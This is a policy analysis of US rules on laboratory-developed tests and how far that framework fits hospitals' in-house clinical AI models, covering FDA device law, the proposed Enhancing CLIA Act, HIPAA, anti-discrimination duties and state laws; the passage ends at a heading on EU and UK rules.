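On 19 September 2025 the FDA removed the ten words from its regulations. Its *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) described the step as ministerial, meaning that the agency was only carrying out the court's order. The notice still had to include an economic analysis, for which the FDA mostly reversed its earlier estimates. It estimated that ending the rule would save $1.44 billion a year and forgo benefits worth $3.72 billion, in 2024 dollars. The government therefore recorded the action as a deregulatory saving, even though its own central estimate of the lost benefits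 was more than twice the savings. The FDA added that the ranges overlapped, so the savings might exceed the lost benefits, and that it had not counted any effect on innovation.

### The Enhancing CLIA Act

On 19 May 2026, Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, introduced a bill that would write the court's result into law and fill some of the gap it left. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8890, would state explicitly that LDTs are not devices and place them under CLIA. Starting two years after enactment, no laboratory could use an LDT on patients without "reasonable assurance" of both analytical and clinical validity.

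The second half of that standard would be new in federal law for LDTs, but it would be easy to meet. The laboratory would need documented evidence that the test achieves its stated purpose. Acceptable evidence ranges from clinical studies to published literature and case histories, and one kind may be enough. No one outside the laboratory would have to review the evidence before the laboratory reports its first patient result.

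A laboratory that wants outside confirmation could apply to a government-approved reviewer, which would have 60 days to decide. The FDA would be one such reviewer, but it would have to apply the bill's standard rather than device law. New York's approval would count automatically. The review would be voluntary, but Medicare's national coverage decisions would treat a favourable one as equal to FDA approval. A laboratory would also need a favourable review before doctors could rely on its test to prescribe a drug whose approval requires testing. Commercial laboratories would therefore have good reasons to apply, but a hospital that tests its own patients would have less to gain.

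A laboratory that fails review could reapply immediately, to the same reviewer or a different one, so it could look for a lenient reviewer. A reviewer that thinks a test will probably cause serious harm must let the laboratory respond. If the problem remains, the reviewer must tell the government, unless the laboratory stops using the test within 10 days.

The bill's provisions on information are stronger. Laboratories would enter the purpose of each LDT and a summary of its performance in a central database with a public website, normally within 30 days of first using the test. For a new test without outside confirmation, they would add a short summary of the evidence for clinical validity. They would have five days to report an undetected error that appears to have led to a death or that threatens public health, and would report other serious harm every quarter. The government could have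 used such a database to trace the biotin problem into LDTs. The health secretary could also demand evidence about a suspect test and order the laboratory to stop using it, but could not delegate that decision to the FDA.

Under the bill, laboratories with the same parent company could share a test, although each would have to verify its performance. If a laboratory commercially distributed its written protocol to unrelated laboratories, the protocol would no longer be an LDT, and the FDA would regulate it as a diagnostic product. Publishing or patenting a protocol would not count as commercial distribution. By covering protocols, the bill goes further than the court did, since a protocol is information and not a physical article.

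If the laboratory takes responsibility for the test, an LDT could also include materials from other companies and software, even software that runs on computers outside the laboratory. The bill extends the definition of a laboratory to facilities that analyse patients' "digital laboratory data", such as images of tissue slides and genetic sequences.

Dunn's bill is unlikely to pass. He had no cosponsor when he introduced it, and he is retiring from Congress. Two House committees have jurisdiction over it. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and another member would have to reintroduce it.

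### CMS asks about its own rules

CMS can change the CLIA regulations without a new law. On 16 July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a request for information on whether rules that took effect in 1992 need updating. The questions include how laboratories should validate tests that the FDA has not cleared or approved, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026). Other subjects include AI, cybersecurity and "data-only" facilities, which interpret genetic data or images without handling samples, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026).

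A request for information does not change anyone's duties. CLP's *Federal Agencies Seek Input Updating Clinical Laboratory Regulations* reports that the agencies said only that the answers might help them decide what action to take, if any. The comment period closed on 14 September. In its reply, the Association for Molecular Pathology defended the current combination of CLIA, accreditation and professional certification, and stressed that laboratories need to be able to develop new tests quickly.

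In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, the pathologist Sundling (2026) took the opposite side. Sundling pointed to Theranos, the blood-testing company whose unreliable results became a scandal in 2015, and urged the public to ask CMS for stronger rules. According to Sundling, the American Society for Clinical Pathology expected CMS to propose looser rules.

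## How far does the comparison between in-house tests and in-house models hold?

The Texas ruling left American laboratories free to build their own tests under CLIA, and some pathologists want to build AI on the same terms. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* (Calderaro, Morement and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pathology department should validate its own algorithms as it already validates its own stains.

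### The case from pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. If the standard dyes don't settle the diagnosis, the department applies further stains, many of which use antibodies to colour one protein. Departments often develop and validate these "homebrew" stains themselves. To test a breast cancer for HER2, a protein that some drugs target, technicians put tissue of known HER2 status on the same slide as the patient's. If the known tissue doesn't colour as it should, the pathologist can't trust the patient's result.

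The stains are imperfect. One called CDX2 helps to show that a tumour began in the bowel, but it misses up to 5% of bowel cancers and colours some cancers of the ovary, stomach and bladder. Pathologists therefore weigh the result against other evidence. Calderaro and colleagues think pathologists could treat an algorithm's output the same way. One suitable task is estimating the share of a tumour's cells that are dividing. Pathologists make this estimate from a stain called Ki-67 and often disagree. The software can lay its findings over the slide for the pathologist to check. Local development would also help patients with rare cancers, because companies have little reason to build tools for them.

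This argument is convincing for counting cells. Calderaro and colleagues cite studies in which different programs for measuring Ki-67 in breast cancer agreed closely, although the studies used past cases. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (Bani, 2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, also finds AI most dependable on narrow tasks with a measurable right answer. The argument is weaker for an algorithm that predicts survival from a tumour's appearance. A coloured map may show which area influenced the prediction, but the pathologist cannot check the map against the tissue, because survival is not visible there.

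Khoury and Sultan (2025), in *Advancing homebrew AI in diagnostic practice*, support the idea but fear that only elite academic centres will be able to carry it out. Many departments lack slide scanners or enough data storage, and few training programmes teach pathologists about AI. If an in-house model contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the pathologist may bear all the liability, and there are no clear precedents. Quality control is also harder, because a model may produce a probability or a graded colour map rather than the distinct result of a conventional stain. Departments that are already short of staff must also watch for drift, the loss of accuracy as scanners, stains or patients change.

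Calderaro and colleagues expect the costs to be reasonable for large hospitals, but the invented hospital has only 150 beds. Its records are already digital, so its two projects don't require slide scanners. The hospital still needs someone who can tell whether the model works, and finding that person may be harder than getting a server.

### Seven features compared

| Feature | In-house blood test | Sepsis flag | Discharge summary |
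|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site use | One laboratory designs and runs it | One hospital runs it, on a base model from elsewhere | Same as the sepsis flag |
| Intended use | The chemistry largely fixes it | The hospital can fix it | The hospital can fix it only in part |
| Accountable director | Required by law | Only if the hospital appoints one | A physician signs each draft, but may not oversee the system |
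| Reference material | Samples of known concentration | Past patients with a known diagnosis | No single correct text |
| Repeatability | Results vary by a few per cent | Can be almost perfect | Wording varies, and no simple measure captures it |
| Proficiency testing | Outside samples for listed substances | No established scheme, though one is feasible | No established scheme, and grading needs physicians |
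| Component supply | Reagents, some sold only for research | A base model under a licence | Same as the sepsis flag |

### Who made it, and for what?

A hospital runs its model itself, as a laboratory runs an LDT, but the hospital may not have designed or made most of the model. At Severance, Meta, Saltlux and a project team working outside the hospital did most of the training.

Calderaro and colleagues argue that a laboratory that adopts an open-source model should become its true manufacturer by retraining it substantially, validating it on local tissue and patients, and monitoring it afterwards. Validation and monitoring are surely the parts that protect patients. Retraining can introduce new errors, so it would be odd to give a hospital more freedom for altering a model than for carefully testing an unaltered one.

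A hospital group can copy a finished model to ten sites in an afternoon. Copying a laboratory test takes instruments, chemicals and trained staff, so it spreads more slowly and each site has a reason to check it. The second hospital to receive a model has different patients, and its staff write notes differently, so the first hospital's validation may not apply there.

The two jobs differ more sharply in intended use. A vitamin D test can only measure vitamin D. A sepsis flag is almost as narrow, because the hospital can specify which patients it covers, what data it reads and how often it runs, and the output is either a flag or no flag.

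Even a narrow tool can have more than one intended use, and each needs its own evidence. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a study in which three pathologists examined 167 slides for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Their average sensitivity, the share of true cases they found, was 81.2% without AI and 93.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the study tested the software as an aid to pathologists, it would not justify letting the software screen slides alone.

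A text generator has far more possible uses than any hospital could test. The uses Google DeepMind lists for MedGemma 1.5, the predecessor of MedGemma 2, include classifying skin images, extracting data from laboratory reports and supporting triage. Staff will find others, as Saint-Luc's physicians did when they asked for possible diagnoses.

The hypothetical hospital can make its model more like an in-house test by removing the chat box. If staff have only a button that drafts a summary from the record, they can't ask the model for a drug dose. But the content of a discharge summary still isn't restricted the way a vitamin D test is restricted to reporting a number. The summary might include "start anticoagulants" when no doctor ordered them, which would turn a record of care into advice that the hospital never validated the model to give.

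### Who is in charge?

A named laboratory director is responsible for every test. Hospital AI often has no such person, according to *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), a policy brief from the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine. Responsibility may lie with clinical departments, IT staff, researchers, administrators or vendors, and many hospitals have no common standard for validating and monitoring their AI systems. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a study of people who work with these systems, found creative local efforts to monitor them but few well-developed practices. One participant wanted the equivalent of a car's service manual, with fixed intervals for each check.

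The existing laboratory director would be responsible for a Ki-67 counter, and Khoury and Sultan would have the director inspect it periodically. A sepsis flag runs on the wards, which have no equivalent post. A hospital could create one, so this difference comes from how hospitals organise themselves rather than from the technology. The hospital would have to decide for itself what qualifications to require.

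For discharge summaries, the signing physician is poorly placed to fill the role because he or she sees one draft at a time. If the model leaves out a drug allergy in one summary out of 50, each physician may see the error once or twice a year and dismiss it, so someone has to review the drafts as a group.

### Controls and repeatability

Both tasks allow some kind of control, but neither control is as good as a sample of known concentration. For the sepsis flag, the hospital can keep a file of past patients and rerun the model on it. But whether a patient had sepsis is partly a judgement, and two doctors reading the same chart may disagree, whereas the vitamin D concentration in a blood sample doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

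Testing on stored cases also misses the most likely kind of failure. A laboratory's control stays the same while the chemicals and the instrument age, so a changed reading reveals a fault. A frozen model's parameters stay the same while the patients, the data and the staff's habits change, so the model will give the same answers on the stored cases as it did last year, however badly it now performs on the wards.

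Suppose the hospital's laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal value of 1 becomes 88, which the model may treat as kidney failure. The model still passes its tests on the stored cases, because they use the old units. A fictitious patient used as a control would expose the fault if its results went through the laboratory's reporting system and into the live record each morning, as real results do.

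For image models, Bani recommends a "challenge set", a small local collection of slides that includes strong and weak stains, thick and thin sections, images from different scanners, and common flaws. The laboratory would test the model on it before first use and after any major change. The set wouldn't catch slow changes in the patient population, but it covers most of what goes wrong in preparing a slide.

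A discharge summary has no single correct version to test against, since two good physicians will write different ones. The hospital can list the facts that each test summary must contain, such as the diagnosis, the medicines and the follow-up appointment, and count omissions. Invented details are harder to count, because no such list would have included the splint that Severance's model made up. To find them, a person has to compare each statement with the record.

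A model can be more repeatable than a blood test. A conventional risk model returns the same score every time it is given the same data. A language model normally picks each next word partly at random, but the hospital can turn this randomness off. The output will then nearly always repeat, though small numerical differences on a busy server can still change which word the model picks.

Two patients in the same condition won't have identical notes, and a model may respond differently to "no fever" and "afebrile". It is therefore useful to know how much the model's answer changes when only the wording does. For a sepsis flag, the hospital can measure this by rephrasing notes and counting how often the flag switches. Summaries are harder to compare, because two drafts may state the same facts in entirely different sentences, or contradict each other while differing only in the word "not".

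### Comparison with other hospitals

Hospitals could have a form of proficiency testing for AI. Calderaro and colleagues suggest that pathology quality societies collect and share test data for algorithms, and the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine calls for outside quality assessment of AI.

A Ki-67 counter that a department has tuned to its own stain may fail on digital slides from elsewhere and still be excellent on the department's own. An organiser would therefore do better to send pieces of tissue, which each department would stain and scan itself. For sepsis, the organiser could write records for fictitious patients, but each hospital would have to convert them into its own format. The organiser would also need new cases for every round, because a model, unlike a chemical reagent, can learn last year's samples if someone includes them in its training data.

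Laboratories can exchange samples when no scheme covers a test, but hospitals would find it harder to exchange patient records, which are difficult to anonymise. Many hospitals also built a local model to keep records on the premises.

### Components sold for research only

Laboratories rarely make every ingredient of a test, and some ingredients are labeled "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." According to RAPS (2013), an association of regulatory specialists, US rules let a company ship a diagnostic product under this label while it is still in the laboratory research phase. Researchers can also buy such products as tools for work unrelated to patients. Sellers do not have to meet most device requirements as long as they do not sell the product for diagnosis.

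Under the FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013), the agency considers how a company sells a product as well as the research-use label. Evidence that the company intends diagnostic use includes clinical claims in advertising, help with clinical validation, routine sales calls to laboratories that do no research, and any suggestion that a laboratory could validate the product and offer it as an LDT. If the evidence as a whole contradicts the label, the product is misbranded. An earlier draft of the guidance would also have counted a seller's knowledge that customers were using the product on patients, but Citeline's *Knowledge Is Not Enough For Enforcement In FDA's Final Research-Use Dx Guidance* reports that the FDA dropped this after companies objected.

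The rule on research products mainly restrains the seller. Many laboratories put these products into their own tests, a practice the FDA had long condemned, according to Malone in *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation*. The FDA's *Definitions and General Oversight*, a set of answers written for the 2024 rule, was more accepting, and made the laboratory responsible for showing that such a component was good enough. In *LDTs in Flux* (2026), a panel discussion among four laboratory specialists, van Wijk distinguishes a component that a laboratory builds into its own test from a complete research kit used unchanged, which the FDA may regard as misbranded. MLO points out that the Texas ruling left the limits on research products in place.

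Like a research-only reagent, a medical base model comes without clearance for any clinical use, and whoever uses it on patients must prove that it works. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which cover earlier MedGemma models, forbid any use that could lead a regulator to consider Google the manufacturer of a medical device. Google supplies the models "as is", and users must compensate it for claims arising from harm that their use causes. If Google reasonably concludes that a hospital's actions may lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer, it can end the licence. The hospital must then delete the model and everything derived from it, whereas a laboratory whose supplier stops selling a reagent can at least use up its stock.

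Google, however, makes public statements that the seller of a research-only reagent could hardly make. Google DeepMind's page for MedGemma 1.5 offers support for clinical decisions, then states that the model's outputs are not intended to directly inform them. Google also keeps a list headed "Real-world clinical applications" of its open health models, which includes cervical cancer screening in Zambia, eye care in India and a tool for health workers in rural Uganda. Google sensibly advises developers to validate and adapt the model for their own use, but when a reagent seller makes a very similar suggestion to laboratories, the FDA treats it as evidence of clinical intent.

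None of this shows that Google has broken a rule. The 2013 guidance covers products for testing specimens from the body, not models that read clinical notes. Google can also reply that it is describing what other developers built. In-house tests and in-house models are therefore alike in who carries the burden of proof, but not in what the supplier may say. The comparison is weaker still for models such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, which hospitals have adapted to medicine. Their developers built them for general use, so they are more like ordinary laboratory glassware than a research reagent.

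Laboratory law has another category that may suit medical base models better. Analyte specific reagents are ingredients, such as antibodies, that recognise one particular substance, and companies may openly sell them for clinical tests. Under the conditions described in Regulatory Focus (2021), the manufacturer may sell them for clinical diagnosis only to CLIA-certified laboratories, and must register with the FDA, list the product and report injuries. The laboratory must also add a statement about the test to each report it sends out. A similar category for base models would let a developer say openly what its model is for, and would give hospitals somewhere to report a fault that other users of the same model probably share. But the sales restriction would be hard to apply to open weights, since anyone may download the file and pass it on.

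### Is laboratory oversight too weak to copy?

CLIA requires neither proof of clinical validity nor outside review of a new test, so critics can fairly ask why hospitals should copy it for AI.

Not requiring evidence of clinical validity would do more harm with a sepsis flag than with a vitamin D test or a Ki-67 counter, because other research already explains what the results of those two tests mean. A sepsis flag makes a claim about the patient's condition rather than measuring a substance. If the hospital had to show only analytical validity, it could prove that the model runs reliably and gives repeatable answers without showing that the patients it flags have sepsis.

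The choice of measure also matters, because accuracy can be misleading when a condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A model that never flags anyone is right about 980 of them, so its accuracy is 98%. Another model catches 16 of the 20 cases and raises 80 false alarms. Its accuracy is only 91.6%, but it is the only one of the two that could help patients. For this reason, Calderaro and colleagues advise against relying on accuracy and prefer measures such as sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct, which is 17% for the second model.

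Defenders of laboratory oversight reply that private accreditation and New York's programme already cover clinical validity. Genzen, also on the *LDTs in Flux* panel, adds that published research should be enough when others have already established a substance's clinical significance. Dietzen gives the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disease in which phenylalanine builds up and damages a child's brain. The evidence for monitoring phenylalanine is overwhelming, and a trial that withheld the test from some children would be unethical. Proving a new marker, however, can be very expensive. Willrich, another panel member, describes four years of work on thousands of samples to show that one test of spinal fluid could replace an older test for multiple sclerosis.

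All four panellists work for laboratories that would bear the cost of stricter rules, but their point about published evidence is sound for established tests. It helps the invented hospital much less. Research on phenylalanine applies to any accurate phenylalanine test, but the hospital can learn little about its own sepsis model from a study of one trained on different records. It has to produce its own evidence, and with 150 beds it may wait a long time for enough cases.

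Not all the panellists think CLIA is sufficient. Van Wijk wants it to set a minimum standard for clinical validity and require LDT developers to have relevant experience. *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* (Herman and Reece, 2024) recommends modelling AI oversight on laboratory regulation but also draws warnings from its history. A hospital could adopt the laboratory model's director, daily controls and written procedures, and also require clinical validity from the start. It should also check when the AI model's flags appear, because a correct flag doesn't help if the doctor has already started antibiotics.

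## Which United States rules apply when a hospital modifies a model?

CLIA doesn't cover software on the wards, so a hospital that ran its AI the way a laboratory runs its tests would be doing so voluntarily. The federal law most likely to apply to the hospital's models is medical device law, and whether it applies depends on what the software is for. A hospital can therefore create a device without changing any of a model's parameters, and retraining alone doesn't make a model a device.

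### When is software a medical device?

An article's status as a device under the statute depends on whether it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so a language model that drafts staff rotas is not a device. The FDA considers the same model a device if a hospital sets it up to detect sepsis. Armoundas and Loscalzo (2026) write in *Do world-wide policy initiatives for regulating health care related artificial intelligence* that device law applies to such a product regardless of who deploys it.

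In December 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
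3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of these criteria. It replaced a 2022 version that critics thought had added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The agency reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which software the FDA intends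 to oversee.

The FDA still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives a single recommendation, because it directs the professional instead of offering options. However, the agency will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Whether the FDA oversees a tool often depends on urgency. The concession covers a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device and intends to oversee it. The FDA reasons that people in a hurry can't check a recommendation properly and are more likely to over-rely on it, a tendency called automation bias.

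### The sepsis flag and the discharge summary

| Criterion | Sepsis flag | Discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Fails if it analyses frequent readings, such as hourly heart rates | Passes if it uses only notes, reports and single test results |
| Medical information | Fails for the same readings | Passes on the same condition |
| Recommendations to a professional | Fails, because an alert is a specific diagnostic output | Passes if it summarises or offers options |
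| Reviewable basis | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Depends on whether the physician can check each statement |

On the FDA's reading, the sepsis flag is clearly a device and the invented hospital is its manufacturer. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Replacing the alarm with a ranked list of patients probably wouldn't change that classification, since staff would still have to act within hours. The hospital would have to meet the duties that device law places on manufacturers, almost certainly including FDA review before use.

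The discharge summary has a much better chance of falling outside device law. The FDA lists discharge papers as an example that can meet the third criterion, and it describes as acceptable software that helps a professional assemble them by gathering possible care instructions, medicines and follow-up. The position changes if the model adds "start anticoagulants" unprompted, because this is a treatment directive. The concession for single recommendations does not apply if other treatments would also be reasonable. The exclusion also does not cover recommendations that the software gives directly to patients, so the physician's edit and signature matter legally as well as clinically.

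The fourth criterion is hard to meet for any language model that makes recommendations. The FDA advises developers to describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in validation. One of its examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device, partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced a recommendation. A hospital would struggle to give a full account of a base model that another organisation trained. It would do better to keep recommendations out of the summary and link each statement to the note it came from, so that a physician can check the draft without understanding the model.

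More specific rules for text generators may follow. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, and it plans to draft guidance over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the agency to hold technology companies responsible for such devices because, the groups say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That request is reasonable for products that hospitals buy, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model is one of its makers, so the same argument would leave much of the responsibility with the hospital.

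A hospital could instead start with a product that the FDA has already cleared. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer may make updates that the FDA accepted in advance, but the plan would not cover a hospital's own retraining.

### Why many academic centres consider themselves exempt

Many academic medical centres are building their own AI systems, and most believe that the FDA has no authority over them, reasoning that its oversight applies only to firms that market across state lines. Gary Weissman, who wrote with Herman and Reece about the lessons of laboratory regulation, described this view to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute.

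A hospital has a weak argument that the FDA lacks authority over its modified model because the model stays within one state. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* traces the FDA's authority to Congress's power over interstate commerce, which courts have interpreted broadly. Under the device statute, courts must also presume a connection with interstate commerce in enforcement cases. The hospital very likely downloaded its base model from a company in another state or country.

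A better version of the argument relies on the statute's requirement that manufacturers notify the FDA before they introduce a device for "commercial distribution". A hospital that keeps its model on its own server arguably isn't distributing it. The FDA rejected this argument when laboratories made it, but Judge Jordan was more sympathetic to it in the 2025 ruling.

Hospitals also argue that modifying a model is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Federal law bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes or administers a *legally marketed* device. This protects a cardiologist who uses a cleared device for an uncleared purpose, but it does not obviously protect a hospital that makes a new device. A Colorado clinic made a similar argument in *United States v. Regenerative Sciences*. It took patients' own stem cells, processed them with other ingredients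 and injected them back. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the mixture was a drug subject to FDA regulation, even though doctors had made it for their patients.

The FDA's general policy on device software includes a narrower exception. Licensed practitioners do not count as manufacturers if they make or alter software solely for their own professional practice and do not promote it for general use by others. Colleagues in a group practice may share the software. A hospital is not a licensed practitioner, and its sepsis flag would monitor patients whose doctors had no part in building it. Both facts would weaken a hospital's argument that it is simply a large group practice.

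*Regulating Information as Medicine* (2024) argues that alarm about AI has led the FDA to claim jurisdiction beyond its statutory and constitutional limits. It also argues that AI tools need close oversight where clinicians use them, which a central agency cannot easily provide. The second point is persuasive, but it supports creating local oversight, and most hospitals have no equivalent of CLIA for AI.

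The FDA's inaction probably reassures hospitals more than any legal argument. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, finds that health systems know some of their software falls under FDA oversight but continue their existing practices because the rules are ambiguous and enforcement is light. There appears to be no public record of the FDA acting against a hospital for using an uncleared sepsis tool.

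The FDA's silence is different from the enforcement discretion that laboratories had, because the agency lists sepsis alerts among the software it intends to focus on. In *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff warns hospitals that building or deploying AI still triggers device obligations. A hospital that relies on the FDA's silence is therefore taking a risk, though the risk seems to have been small so far.

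Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks the law should neither treat these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. A framework limited to academic centres would not help the hypothetical hospital.

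### Would the 2025 ruling protect hospital software?

Judge Jordan held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service and that a device must be a physical thing. A hospital could make the same argument about its model. The model is a list of numbers that never leaves the building, the hospital sells no copies, and doctors weigh the model's output along with everything else they know. The argument fits the discharge summary especially well, because the software helps a physician write a document that the physician then signs.

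The main difficulty with arguing that software can never be a device is that Congress later excluded some software functions from the original definition, in 2016, and set conditions for the exclusion. Those conditions would be pointless if the argument were right. Jordan also worried that the FDA's reading had no clear limit to keep the agency out of medical practice, but the four criteria set one for decision support.

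The ruling also relied on CLIA, which has no counterpart for hospital software. Several federal agencies have partial authority over such software, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single body coordinates oversight throughout a system's life. A court therefore could not easily conclude that Congress had assigned this oversight to an agency other than the FDA.

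The sepsis flag also involves less professional judgement than a laboratory test, because the software analyses the chart and produces a result before anyone looks. Little published commentary addresses how the ruling would apply to hospital software, and a district court's decision does not bind other judges. The FDA would probably win an argument over whether the sepsis flag can be a device, but the hospital would have a better chance of showing that it never distributed one.

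UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* recommends one approach to overseeing health AI tools, whoever develops them. This recommendation is supported by the fact that the model's flag would be no safer if the hospital won the argument over whether it had distributed the model.

### Sharing the model with another hospital

The argument that a hospital is not commercially distributing its model is weaker once a second hospital uses the model. But FDA regulations do not count a transfer between establishments with the same parent company as commercial distribution, so a hospital group that copies a model to ten of its own sites can still largely rely on that argument.

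Giving the model to an unrelated hospital is riskier. The original hospital can no longer claim that the software is solely for its own practice, and if it promotes the model for general use, it looks much like any other manufacturer. Not charging for the model may help a little, since the FDA defines commercial distribution in terms of devices "held or offered for sale". If the second hospital then retrains the model, it becomes a maker too, and the two hospitals would need to agree on who investigates errors.

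Sharing the method is safer than sharing the weights. The first hospital could hand over its training code, test plan and list of known faults, and the second could train on its own records. This also avoids sending out a model that may have memorised patient data.

### Discrimination

Several other duties apply whether or not the FDA acts. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools" and requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The department's Office for Civil Rights has been able to enforce these duties since 2025, according to Armoundas and Loscalzo.

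The rule applies to simple scoring charts as well as AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, told MIT News that the rule should prompt fairer versions of the older tools hospitals already use. The rule makes no exception for tools that a hospital built itself. When the Office for Civil Rights issued it, the office said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, and whether the hospital had adapted or customised the tool. The office may therefore expect more of a hospital that fine-tunes a model.

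Removing race from the data is not enough to prevent bias. Conteh and colleagues cite a study by Obermeyer and others of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race, but it used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

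A small hospital will find such bias hard to detect. Suppose it treats 60 patients for sepsis in a year, six of whom speak little English. The flag catches 45 of the other 54, or 83%, but only four of the six, or 67%. The gap is large, but one more correct flag among the six would have closed it. The hospital should still review the two missed cases, because notes taken through an interpreter may be shorter and give the model less information.

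### Training on patients' records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals and their contractors use identifiable patient records. It has no special rule for training AI. A hospital may use records without patients' permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include improving the quality of its own care. Fine-tuning a model to write the hospital's own discharge summaries probably qualifies, although the hospital should use no more data than the job requires.

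If the main purpose is to produce knowledge that applies elsewhere, the project is research, and the hospital generally needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. A project can become research after it starts, for instance when a team that began by improving its own summaries decides to develop a model for other hospitals. An outside company that handles identifiable records for training must sign a contract accepting HIPAA's restrictions.

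De-identified data fall outside these limits. To de-identify data, the hospital can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Both methods are difficult to apply to clinical notes. Software can delete names reliably enough, but it may miss a phrase such as "the mayor's wife", which identifies the patient to people who live nearby.

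### Transparency in record systems

The federal health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, certifies electronic record systems. Its HTI-1 rule requires a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified system to give users details such as the tool's training data, logic and performance. People often call this information an AI model card.

The rule would not require a model card for the invented hospital's model. According to HIT Consultant's (2025) summary of the federal rules, the disclosure duty covers tools supplied by the record system's developer but not third-party or internally developed ones. Doctors may therefore have a right to more information about a tool that came with the record system than about one their own hospital retrained.

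The existing duty may not last. ASTP/ONC's HTI-5 rule, still a proposal as of late August 2026, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. In its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal, the office says it would "fully remove" the model card requirements to reduce costs for developers and providers. The *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows this change taking effect as soon as a final rule does.

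Model cards can reveal serious flaws. UC San Diego describes a widely deployed sepsis model that performed poorly because it used prescriptions for intravenous antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, though doctors who prescribe them already suspect an infection. A list of the model's inputs would have shown hospitals this flaw before they bought it. The invented hospital could easily make the same mistake in its own training data, so it has good reason to write a model card even though nobody requires one.

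### State laws

Every state introduced legislation on AI in 2025, according to *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in *JAMA*. Laws about how clinicians use AI usually apply regardless of who built it. Since January 2025, for example, California has required hospitals to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their clinical information, and to explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A hospital would therefore need to include the notice in automatic follow-up messages but not in summaries that a physician edits and signs, even if the same model wrote both.

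The AAMC, which represents academic hospitals and medical schools, told the federal government in 2026 that an unclear patchwork of state laws was a barrier to adopting AI. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A hospital should assume its state's laws still apply unless Congress or a court overrides them.

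Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that some states are also setting up sandboxes, programmes in which developers can test healthcare AI under supervision. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work. A sandbox could help a small hospital gather that proof. The state might relax some of its own rules during the test, but it can't waive HIPAA or federal device law.

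## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat devices that hospitals make for themselves?

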